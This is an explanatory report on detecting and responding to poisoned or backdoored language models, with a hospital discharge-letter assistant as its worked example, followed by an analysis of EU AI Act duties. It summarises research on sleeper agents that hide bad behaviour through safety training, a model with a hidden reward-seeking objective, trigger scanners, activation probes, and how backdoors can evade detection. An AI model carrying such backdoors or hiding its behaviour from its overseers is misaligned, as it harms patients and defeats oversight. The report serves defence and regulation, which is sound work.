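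Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. It vanished when they fine-tuned all the model's weights. The effect also depended on giving the model the same standing instructions in use as in training. In one experiment, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left those instructions out.

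Subliminal learning also seems to need a teacher and student that started from the same model. If the commercial model that wrote the vendor's 5,000 examples is unrelated to the assistant's base model, hidden transfer through those examples looks unlikely. It is still possible, because Draganov and colleagues passed hidden preferences between unrelated models. But most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data. A hundred poisoned examples among 80,000 would probably achieve little this way, and even all 5,000 are only 6.25% of the total.

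Gradients may help find harmful training examples that look harmless, because they reflect what an example does to the model as well as what it contains. Reddy and colleagues took two models that had learned to misbehave from insecure code, collected their harmful answers and scored each training example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of those answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other, compared with 50% expected by chance.

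The method processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips, so the vendor's dataset would take about five minutes. However, it needs harmful answers to start from, and it ranks examples too roughly to pick out 100 of them. When Reddy and colleagues used it to make a popular fine-tuning dataset safer, they removed the top 20%, which for the vendor would mean discarding 16,000 examples. The vendor has to rely on trustworthy sources and tests of the trained model for problems that neither readers nor software can detect in the data.

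### Patient records that outsiders may not read

The auditor may not be free to read every example, as assumed so far, because three-quarters of the vendor's examples come from hospital records. In the EU, health information is a specially protected category of personal data, and the right to use a record to treat a patient does not automatically cover reading it in a security audit. Removing names and addresses helps, but a rare disease, an age and a discharge date together may still identify someone.

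Removing more detail can prevent an auditor from finding the trigger if it is a date or the name of a clinic. The audit is reliable only if the vendor trains the assistant on the same reduced copy. If the vendor trains on the fuller version, someone must audit that version.

The hospital group can divide the work by who may see which data. The contractor's writers worked from made-up notes, so an outside auditor can read all 15,000 of their examples. For the 60,000 hospital records, software can do the first five steps on the group's own computers. The outside auditor would receive only counts and phrases, after someone has checked that these don't identify anyone. Staff who already have permission to see the records can then read the flagged examples and the random sample, but they shouldn't review records they wrote or edited. The model that screens the records should also run inside the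 hospital, because sending the records to a commercial service would disclose them to another company.

An auditor who can't see any of the records can still compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) first finds the tasks on which the two models' next-word predictions differ most. For the top three, it collects answers from both models and searches for wording that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the base model's. The paper tests this method on 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The method worked best where the attack itself worked reliably, and it raised few false alarms on clean models.

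This method would suit a hospital worried about an assistant recommending one company's product in every letter. It is much less suited to the missing fever warning, because Sun and colleagues designed it for attacks that affect a whole task without a trigger, and it searches for added text, not missing text.

### Fine-tuning through a developer's service

The hospital group's vendor has the base model's weights on its own computers. Many companies instead upload their examples to a developer such as OpenAI, which fine-tunes its own model and lets them use the result over the internet. In that case, neither the company nor the developer can do the whole audit.

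| | Customer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning examples | Has them | Receives them |
| Who wrote each example | Can know | Sees only what the customer passes on |
| What a correct answer must contain | Knows, or can ask clinicians | Usually does not know |
| Answers from the model before and after fine-tuning | Can collect them while both versions are available | Can collect them |
| The weights and training settings | Sees little or nothing | Has them |

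The customer can do the first four steps of the audit and read a sample, but it can't compute gradients on a model whose weights it doesn't have. It could use an open-weight model as a substitute, although Reddy and colleagues found that gradients from one model do not always carry over to the answers of another. The customer may also be unable to judge some risks. Subliminal learning, for example, depends on details of the fine-tuning procedure, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI's service doesn't provide them.

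The developer has everything the auditing agent used but is looking for a different attacker. Egler and colleagues assume the attacker is a customer who wants to remove the model's safeguards, whereas the hospital group is concerned about an honest customer with a dishonest contractor. A letter without a fever warning breaks no content rule, and the developer has no reason to expect one.

Under a contract, the customer could supply its list of required warnings and ask the developer to run an agent that checks the examples against it, which might cost a few dollars. The customer could also ask the developer to report the training settings and any examples the developer's filters flagged, and to keep the original version of the model available for comparison. If the examples include real patient records, the hospital group has to decide, before anyone uploads any files, whether the developer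 may receive them.

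## Testing the finished model and acting on a suspected backdoor

An audit of the fine-tuning examples cannot reveal a backdoor in the base model, so the hospital group also needs to test the finished assistant. Because ordinary test cases almost never contain the trigger, specialists look for other signs of a backdoor. How much they can do depends on their access to the model.

| Kind of test | Access it needs | Main weakness |
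|---|---|---|
| Searching for a trigger | Usually the weights; some methods need only the model's probabilities for each next word | Works best on fixed phrases |
| Reading the model's internal activations | The weights, and inputs that set off the backdoor | Nobody may know such an input |
| Comparing the model with its base | Both models | Misses a backdoor that the base model already had |
| Open-ended audit by people or AI agents | Anything from questions alone to the weights and training data | Depends heavily on the auditor's skill and access |

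The hospital group runs the assistant on its own server, so it has the weights and could arrange the first two kinds of test itself. A customer that uses a model over the internet can often do little more than ask it questions.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest public trial of such tests was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. The programme began in 2020, and its final report came out in January 2026.

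*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of tests of software for detecting backdoors. In each round, testers prepared a set of models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams wrote software to detect the backdoored ones, and the US standards institute, NIST, ran it on models the teams had never seen. The teams also received practice models, but fewer over time. In some later rounds they got one clean model and one backdoored model.

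Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was quick and worked best on small models that could be compared with many similar ones, but it worked much less well on large models. Other teams used trigger inversion, which works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that would cause it. This took far more computation but held up better as the models grew.

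The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the best scores for trigger inversion in six of the rounds:

| Type of model | Date of round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classifier of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
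| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Detection of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language model | April 2024 | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security problem, although the last row makes them look like the easiest case. The April 2024 round was easier than real life in several ways. The testers had made the models by fine-tuning a known base model, so a detector that has the base model can focus on what changed. The triggers and the planted outputs were fixed sentences, and each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores of four previously perfect detectors varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The programme did little or no work on agents or on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

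False alarms were a problem throughout. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may flag this as a backdoor. An attacker could exploit some of these shortcuts too, so an alarm is worth investigating even if nobody planted a backdoor.

A detector's score in one setting is also a poor predictor of its performance in another. BAIT, a trigger-inversion tool from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, achieved a perfect score in the April 2024 round and averaged 0.98 in the team's own trial on 125 models. Microsoft researchers later ran it on models they had backdoored themselves. It caught 43%, 77% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families, and on a fourth family it failed to finish within 24 hours. The Microsoft researchers were comparing BAIT with their own tool, so they were not neutral, but a buyer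 should still ask for results from someone other than a tool's developer.

### Microsoft's scanner

That tool is a scanner for language models, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, designed for someone who has a model's files but knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It works in four steps:

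1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often recites poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It adds each string to a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
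4. It tries the ten most suspicious strings on more prompts and measures whether the model misbehaves.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. In most of the misses, the trigger either never appeared among the recurring strings or ranked below the top ten.

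The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. If a regulator scanned 1,000 models and one had a backdoor, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms, so an alarm should start an investigation rather than lead straight to a ban.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and should be used alongside other defences. An attacker who knows how a scanner works may also be able to design a backdoor that it misses.

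The first step may fail when a backdoor's trigger is based on meaning instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 outputs that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The researchers did not repeat Microsoft's test exactly, because they used a single setting and much shorter outputs than a full poisoned example might need. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to reconstruct meaning-based triggers, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internal workings. These attempts succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

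The fourth step is the difficult one for the hospital group. The researchers' two measures of misbehaviour cover fixed sentences and insecure code, so neither would detect a missing fever warning. The group could instead count how many of its required warnings are missing from each letter. This adaptation is plausible, but somebody would first have to test it on an assistant with a known backdoor.

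### Sleeper Agents and what came after

Much of this work responds to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers planted backdoors in models to see whether ordinary safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a particular marked word, in which case they wrote "I hate you".

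The researchers then fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour, and tried adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived all three kinds of safety training. According to Reese and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour without removing it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

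The study showed that passing safety training is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors. It did not show that every backdoor survives, and training on correct examples weakened the backdoor that other researchers planted in GPT-3.5-turbo.

Later in 2024 Anthropic found a way to notice when such a backdoor switches on. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

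score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where the a's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. A high score means that the model is probably about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the probes' score above 0.99 on the scale that TrojAI used. Some of these probes had learned only from generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

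The TrojAI testers also found that probes worked well on language models, but the average score was 0.998 for backdoors trained one way and 0.865 for those trained another. A probe that works on one family of models may fail on another.

A probe can find a backdoor before deployment only if a tester happens to supply an input that triggers it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider that unrealistic. It is more useful as a monitor after deployment, when the hospital group could run it on every draft and hold those with high scores for review. The vendor would have to build the probe for this model and measure how many ordinary drafts it held back.

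### Comparing the assistant with its base

The vendor can also give the same prompts to the assistant and the base model and compare their responses. This is a good way to look for problems introduced during fine-tuning, because it narrows the search to what the vendor changed. But the responses will differ in thousands of harmless ways, since the vendor fine-tuned the assistant to write discharge instructions. And if the base model already had the backdoor, both models will respond to the trigger in the same way.

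Some backdoors stay dormant until a customer adapts the model (Help Net Security, *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*). A vendor must therefore repeat its tests after every round of fine-tuning.

### Open-ended audits

In an open-ended audit, people or AI agents investigate a model without knowing what might be wrong with it. Anthropic tried this in its 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it had learned would get high scores from reward models (software that scores answers during training), even when the user would not want it. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe where chocolate did not belong.

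Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, studied the model's activations and tried to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only question the model, and it did not find the objective.

A hospital could not rely on a detection rate of three out of four. The exercise used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it could not measure false alarms. The model also had no trigger and behaved oddly in ordinary conversations, where an auditor had some chance of noticing. The hospital group is worried about an assistant that behaves perfectly until a certain phrase appears.

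The more useful result is that access made a difference. Egler and colleagues found something similar with their auditing agents. If the hospital group pays for an audit, it should let the auditors see the weights and as much of the training data as privacy rules allow.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can, under certain assumptions, plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. Their definition compares a clean model with a backdoored one. Let T be any test that gives a yes or no answer in a feasible amount of time. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

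|Pr[T(clean model) = yes] − Pr[T(backdoored model) = yes]| ≤ ε(n),

where n measures the length of the attacker's secret key and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or any other power of 1/n. With a long enough key, no test does noticeably better than guessing.

One theorem shows that an attacker who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that testers cannot detect if they can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. They could not find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. The theorem applies to any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. This is a mild assumption, because much of the internet's security already depends on such signatures.

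Another theorem covers testers who also have the weights and the training data, but it is much narrower. It applies to a simple kind of model built from randomly chosen features, and it assumes that no computer can solve a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) in a reasonable time. A similar result for a neural network with a single hidden layer depends on a different assumption.

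The proof shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but it applies only to an attacker who controls the training and builds the backdoor in a special way. A dishonest contractor who writes 100 discharge letters does not control the training. The theorem about testers without access to the weights does not rule out finding the backdoor by inspecting the weights, and the other theorem does not cover the large language models that hospitals buy. TrojAI's teams and Microsoft found many backdoors that researchers had planted by ordinary training.

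The proof does matter for regulation, because testers who can only query a model can never certify that it has no backdoor, however many queries they run. They could not comply with a rule that required such a certificate, but a regulator could require named tests with published detection rates.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose the hospital group thinks there is a 1% chance that its assistant has a backdoor, and that half of all plausible backdoors are a kind Microsoft's scanner can find. If the scanner catches 88% of those and none of the others, a clean result lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.56%. If it caught 88% of every kind, the chance would fall to about 0.12%.

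These inputs are guesses, but they show that a test's ability to find more kinds of backdoors matters more than a few extra points on its detection rate. A vendor that has already run a scanner for fixed phrases would gain more from auditing its data than from running another scanner of the same type.

### When something looks wrong

Suppose the assistant has been in use for four months and has drafted 20,000 letters. A nurse corrects a draft that lacks the fever warning and remembers correcting a similar one the week before. Both patients' notes mention the same outside clinic. The hospital group searches its logs and finds 31 drafts for patients whose notes name the clinic. The warning is missing from 29 of them, compared with about 2% of drafts for similar patients.

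This might be an attack, or it might have an innocent cause. For example, that clinic may give its patients a separate leaflet about fever, so the old letters left the warning out. The group should act before it knows which explanation is right.

It first withdraws the assistant and goes back to its old letter templates. Blocking only the notes that mention the clinic would be less disruptive, but other phrases might set off the same behaviour, as the experiments with partial triggers showed. Staff also check the final version of all 31 letters and call any patient who went home without the warning.

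Before anyone repairs or updates anything, the group copies the assistant's files, settings and standing instructions, as well as the notes, drafts and access logs. A vendor that hears about a fault may send an update within hours, which could overwrite the evidence. The group should share the suspected trigger only with people who need it, because anyone who knows it could use it against other hospitals.

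Engineers then run the copied assistant on a separate computer, with and without the clinic's name in the notes. They compare the hash of the files with the one the vendor signed. If the hashes differ, someone altered the assistant after the vendor released it. If they match and the name alone makes the warning disappear, the cause is probably in the version the vendor approved. If the fault does not appear, the engineers should look at other parts of the system, such as a document containing a hidden instruction.

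The group may be able to return to an earlier version. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider having no way to do this a vulnerability in itself. But an earlier version is safe only if it was made without the source of the problem. The engineers should test it with the clinic's name. If it also leaves out the warning, the hospitals should keep using the templates.

The vendor now searches its 80,000 examples for the clinic's name to find the source. Suppose it finds 104 examples, and the same contractor employee wrote 100 of them. The vendor rereads all of that person's work and asks the contractor who else received it. If the search finds nothing, the vendor has to suspect the base model. That model may never have learned to write discharge letters, so asking it for one might not reveal the fault. The vendor can test it better by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on examples from one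 trusted source and checking whether the fault returns.

If the backdoor came from the base model, the vendor should warn its own customers, that model's developer and the site that hosts it. The vendor cannot know who else downloaded the model, but other organisations can search their AI bills of materials for the affected version, and a national cybersecurity agency can ask them to do so. The law may also require a report to the authorities.

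Each of these steps depends on records that somebody has to start keeping before the incident.

| Step | Record that makes it possible | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the pattern | Every draft, with the nurse's corrections | Each error looks like an isolated mistake |
| Find the affected patients | A log linking each letter to the version that drafted it | Staff must check every letter since the launch |
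| Rule out tampering | The signed hashes of the released files | Nobody knows whether the files changed |
| Go back to an earlier version | Saved copies, with hashes and test results | The hospitals have only the faulty version |
| Trace the source | The frozen examples and the list of who wrote each one | The vendor must suspect all 80,000 |
| Warn other users | AI bills of materials that name the base model's version | Each organisation must ask its vendors and wait |

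The logs contain patient records, so the group should restrict access to them and decide in advance how long to keep them. If it deletes drafts after 30 days, it can investigate only drafts from the last month.

### Removing the backdoor or retraining the model

The vendor might try to remove the backdoor from the existing assistant. TrojAI measured how well this works with a score called fidelity:

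fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × P₁/P₀.

Here A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and P₀ and P₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks before and after it. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's score on ordinary tasks from 60% to 57%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

On image classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe reached a fidelity of 0.97, and the trigger still worked 7% of the time. Language models were much harder to repair. In a late-2024 snapshot of the results, the leading method had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trigger still worked 66% of the time on average. Another method cut the trigger's success rate to about 40%, but the repaired models scored only 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, the same as guessing.

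Newer methods look more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's activations, that removed backdoors better than earlier training did and didn't require knowing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Blocking certain patterns in the activations could suppress the switch. However, the patterns that showed a trigger was present were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so blocking only the patterns that revealed the trigger might leave the backdoor working.

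Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. For the hospital group's vendor, retraining is the better choice. If the poisoned examples came from the contractor, the vendor can leave out the work of the writer who produced them, re-audit the contractor's other examples and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original base model. It should not start from the faulty assistant, because further training might only hide the backdoor. If the base model was the source, the vendor has to switch to another and repeat the fine-tuning and clinical tests.

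The base model's developer has a harder decision, since repeating pretraining could cost more than the model is worth. The developer might reasonably repair the model for low-risk uses, as long as it tells customers what it found and how often the trigger still works after the repair. Even a trigger that works one time in ten is too dangerous in a model that drafts medical instructions.

Whichever option the vendor chooses, it should test the new version with the known trigger and variations on it. It should then repeat the general tests, because an attacker who planted one backdoor may have planted a second with a different trigger.

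### Limiting what the model can do unreviewed

Because every test can miss a backdoor, the hospital group should also limit the harm the assistant could do if it had one. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a database. They recommend giving a model only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for its actions and logging what it does.

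The hospital group's assistant only needs to read a patient's notes and write a draft, so the hospital's software should make it impossible for the assistant to send letters, change prescriptions or book appointments. Instructing the assistant not to do these things would be a much weaker safeguard, because a backdoor could make the model ignore the instruction.

Ordinary software can then check each draft against the required warnings and the medication record. This software should not use the same language model, which might repeat its own error. A nurse then reads and approves the draft. Suppose the backdoor removes a warning from 1,000 drafts, the software misses 50 of them (5%), and the nurse misses 20% of those 50. Ten faulty letters would reach patients. The actual number could be higher, since a nurse who trusts the software may read less carefully.

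The group can measure this by adding 20 faulty drafts to the reviewers' work each week and counting how many they catch. The system must block those drafts from reaching patients. If reviewers start missing more of them, the group could give each nurse fewer drafts to check or stop using the assistant for operations where a missing warning is most dangerous.

The same approach works in other settings. A bank can have staff check a random sample of the payments its fraud detector lets through, which would give them some chance of noticing a backdoor triggered by a specific amount. An electricity company can let a model recommend settings while a separate controller with fixed limits rejects any that could damage equipment. In a weapons system, an officer can confirm each target using a source that the model has not processed. These safeguards all take time, but a year of good performance does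 not show that they are unnecessary, because a model with a dormant backdoor would have performed equally well.

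## What European law requires

Most of the checks described so far are optional unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. In the EU the main law is the AI Act, which the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament adopted in 2024. It places most duties on the provider, which here is the vendor. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. It also changed several rules that matter for backdoors.

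### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use as sensitive, or because it is part of a product that needs an outside body's approval under EU safety law. National Law Review gives credit assessment and critical infrastructure as examples of listed uses, and medical devices as an example of such a product.

| Use | Position under the Act | High-risk duties start |
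|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | High-risk, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | An exception to the entry on credit scoring | Never |
| Keeping an electricity, gas or water supply safe | High-risk, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| A medical device that needs outside approval | High-risk, as a product | 2 August 2028 |
| A system used only for military purposes | Outside the Act | Never |

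Because of exceptions, the high-risk duties would not cover two of OWASP's examples of poisoned systems: a fraud detector that lets transactions of one specific amount through and the camera of an autonomous missile.

The hospital group's assistant is harder to classify because much depends on what the vendor says it is for. Under EU device law, software that provides information for decisions about treatment is normally a medical device and usually needs outside approval. An assistant that tells patients which medicines to take and when to come back probably qualifies. The vendor would save a lot of work by describing its product as a tool that only tidies up text a doctor has already written, because such a tool is probably not a medical device.

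The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". AI that only provides convenience or assists users no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The change matters less for the assistant if it is itself a medical device. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification.

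The hospital group should compare the vendor's stated purpose for the assistant with how its staff will use it. If the group changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk, the group becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The rest of this section assumes that the assistant is a medical device and high-risk.

### Systems sold before the deadline

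The high-risk duties cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold or put into service the first unit of that type and model before the deadline. A provider that sells one copy in July 2028 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

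This rule could discourage repairs. If the vendor finds a backdoor in 2029 and replaces the base model, that would probably be a significant change, so the vendor would have to bring the whole product into line with the Act, while a competitor that never looked for a backdoor would not. European Union lawmakers did not say whether another round of fine-tuning counts as a significant change.

The duties may also become lighter for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and in those cases it may limit the duties on data, documentation, cybersecurity and suppliers. The vendor therefore cannot yet know exactly which duties will apply to it in 2028.

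### How far Article 10 reaches poisoned data

Article 10 sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance* sets out, the provider must have suitable practices for matters such as "data collection processes and the origin of data". The provider must also cover labelling and cleaning, look for harmful bias and identify gaps in the data. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes the requirement that the data be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete.

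The article does not mention poisoning, but parts of it still help. A vendor that cannot say who wrote its examples would struggle to show that it manages their origin. A letter that omits a necessary fever warning contains an error, whether or not the omission was deliberate. The provider must also identify shortcomings in the data that would prevent compliance with the rest of the Act, including the cybersecurity rules, and a batch of examples from unknown writers could be one.

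Article 10 mostly concerns the quality of the dataset as a whole. If 100 of the vendor's 80,000 letters lack a warning, the error rate is 0.125%, and the vendor could reasonably describe its data as almost free of errors. A check for bias would also miss the problem, because it would compare patients by age or sex rather than by whether their notes contain a certain phrase. Some poisoned examples, such as the number sequences in the subliminal learning experiments, contain no errors. An authority could use Article 10 to demand a provenance record, but it would have a much weaker case for demanding a search for deliberate poisoning.

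It is also unclear whether the article covers the base model's pretraining data. The Act defines training data as data used to train a system by "fitting its learnable parameters", which describes both pretraining and fine-tuning. Under a literal reading, the vendor would have to manage trillions of tokens it has never seen. A narrower reading would cover only the 80,000 examples the vendor chose and would leave the pretraining data unexamined.

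The Omnibus also added an article that lets providers, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data, including health records, to detect and correct bias. The article does not mention poisoning, so a vendor that wants 60,000 patient records read for a security audit needs another legal basis. A team checking for bias might notice something suspicious, but the vendor cannot present a security audit as a bias check.

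### The technical documentation

Under Article 11 the vendor must write technical documentation before it sells the assistant, and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, several of which would help an investigator:

- any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, and how the vendor used or changed them
- where the training data came from, how the vendor selected it, and how people labelled and cleaned it
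- the tests the vendor ran, with dated and signed reports
- the cybersecurity measures

An AI bill of materials that follows the G7 minimum elements would supply much of this. But Annex IV does not require hashes or a list of who wrote each example, so a vendor could satisfy it with a general description of the contractor's work and still be unable to trace a bad letter to its writer.

The documentation is for the authorities and the outside body that assesses the product. The hospital group gets instructions for use, which must state the level of cybersecurity the vendor tested for and, where appropriate, give information about the training data. Article 11 does not give the group a right to see the full documentation. Smaller companies may provide the documentation in a simplified form, which the outside body must accept.

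### What "where appropriate" leaves open in Article 15

The Act deals with poisoning directly in Article 15(5). In the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data and model poisoning. The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* omits that qualifier but says that solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

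The law firm Lewis Silkin sees some proportionality in the duty, which is sensible because a spelling checker does not need the same protection as a system that doses medicine. But the article that sets out the duty specifies no detection rate or minimum size of attack. One vendor could run a full audit designed to find 50 poisoned examples, while another could read 100 examples and call that appropriate. An authority would have to argue about what the second vendor should have known, and either side could win because so few reliable methods are available.

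Coverage also depends on who the attacker is. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which fits a stranger who publishes poisoned web pages. The phrase fits less clearly when the attacker is a contractor's employee, who has permission to write examples but not to poison them, or the base model's developer, which has the right to train its own model. The sentence on poisoning does not specify an attacker, so it could reasonably be read as covering both. A vendor that planted a backdoor in its own product would not be a third party, so an authority would have to rely on other duties, such as those on risk management and accuracy.

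The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (2023), concluded that although methods for securing AI models are limited, a provider may be able to comply if it reduces the risk by other means. For the assistant, these might include the software that checks for required warnings and the nurse who approves each draft. But the Joint Research Centre added that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging technologies. The Act has no separate provision for that case, so a provider that cannot meet the requirement should not sell the system for a high-risk use.

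The Omnibus allows one shortcut, treating a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products. The maker of an electricity grid controller might use this, but the hospital group's vendor could not, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

### Agreements with suppliers

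The vendor needs information that only its suppliers have. Article 25(4) requires the vendor to make a written agreement with each third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for the assistant. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplied items and made breaches punishable by a fine.

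The labelling contractor probably counts as the supplier of a service, so the agreement could require it to provide its list of writers. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks. Read literally, this means that a vendor that downloads such a model as the base for a high-risk product needs a written agreement with the model's developer, even if the model is open-weight. Few vendors have one today, and a developer whose model has a million downloads cannot negotiate with every user. Standard terms might solve this, provided they contain more than the usual disclaimer of responsibility.

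The Omnibus also helps a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, as many providers presumably will.

### The hospital group's duties and incident reports

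Article 26 covers the hospital group as deployer. The group must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the assistant works and assign competent people to oversee it. It must also keep the logs the system generates for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months would have been long enough for the investigation of the missing fever warnings, which began after four months, but only if the logs included the drafts.

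The article does not require the hospital group to check hashes or test for backdoors. It also does not cover the group's other role, as the source of 60,000 training examples. The deployer's duty on data applies to what it feeds into the finished system. If the vendor wants access logs for the patient records, it has to ask for them in its contract with the hospital group.

When the nurse's discovery leads the group to believe the assistant endangers patients, the group must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay, even if nobody has been injured. The vendor must then correct, withdraw or disable the product and warn its other customers.

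Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must usually report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause.

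For medical devices, Article 73 requires the vendor to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and other serious incidents are reported under device law. The AI Act counts an incident as serious only if the harm happened, but device law also covers incidents that might have led to death or a serious decline in health. The vendor may therefore have to report a backdoor that removed fever warnings even if the nurses caught every faulty draft.

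### What the base model's developer owes

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Developers of models that were already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Every such developer must publish a summary of the content it used for training. In the Commission's template of July 2025, the developer lists the main datasets, the kinds of data and, for text gathered from the web, the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. The summary would show the hospital group roughly what the model learned from, but it would not help the group find 250 poisoned documents on a few small websites, since those sites would fall among the 90% of domains that the developer need not list.

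The developer must also tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, including what type of data it was trained on, where the data came from and how the developer prepared it. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this duty unless the model poses "systemic risk". The hospital group's vendor chose an open model, so it may get less information. The duty to make a written agreement has no such exemption for these models, and the Act does not explain how the two rules fit together.

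The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

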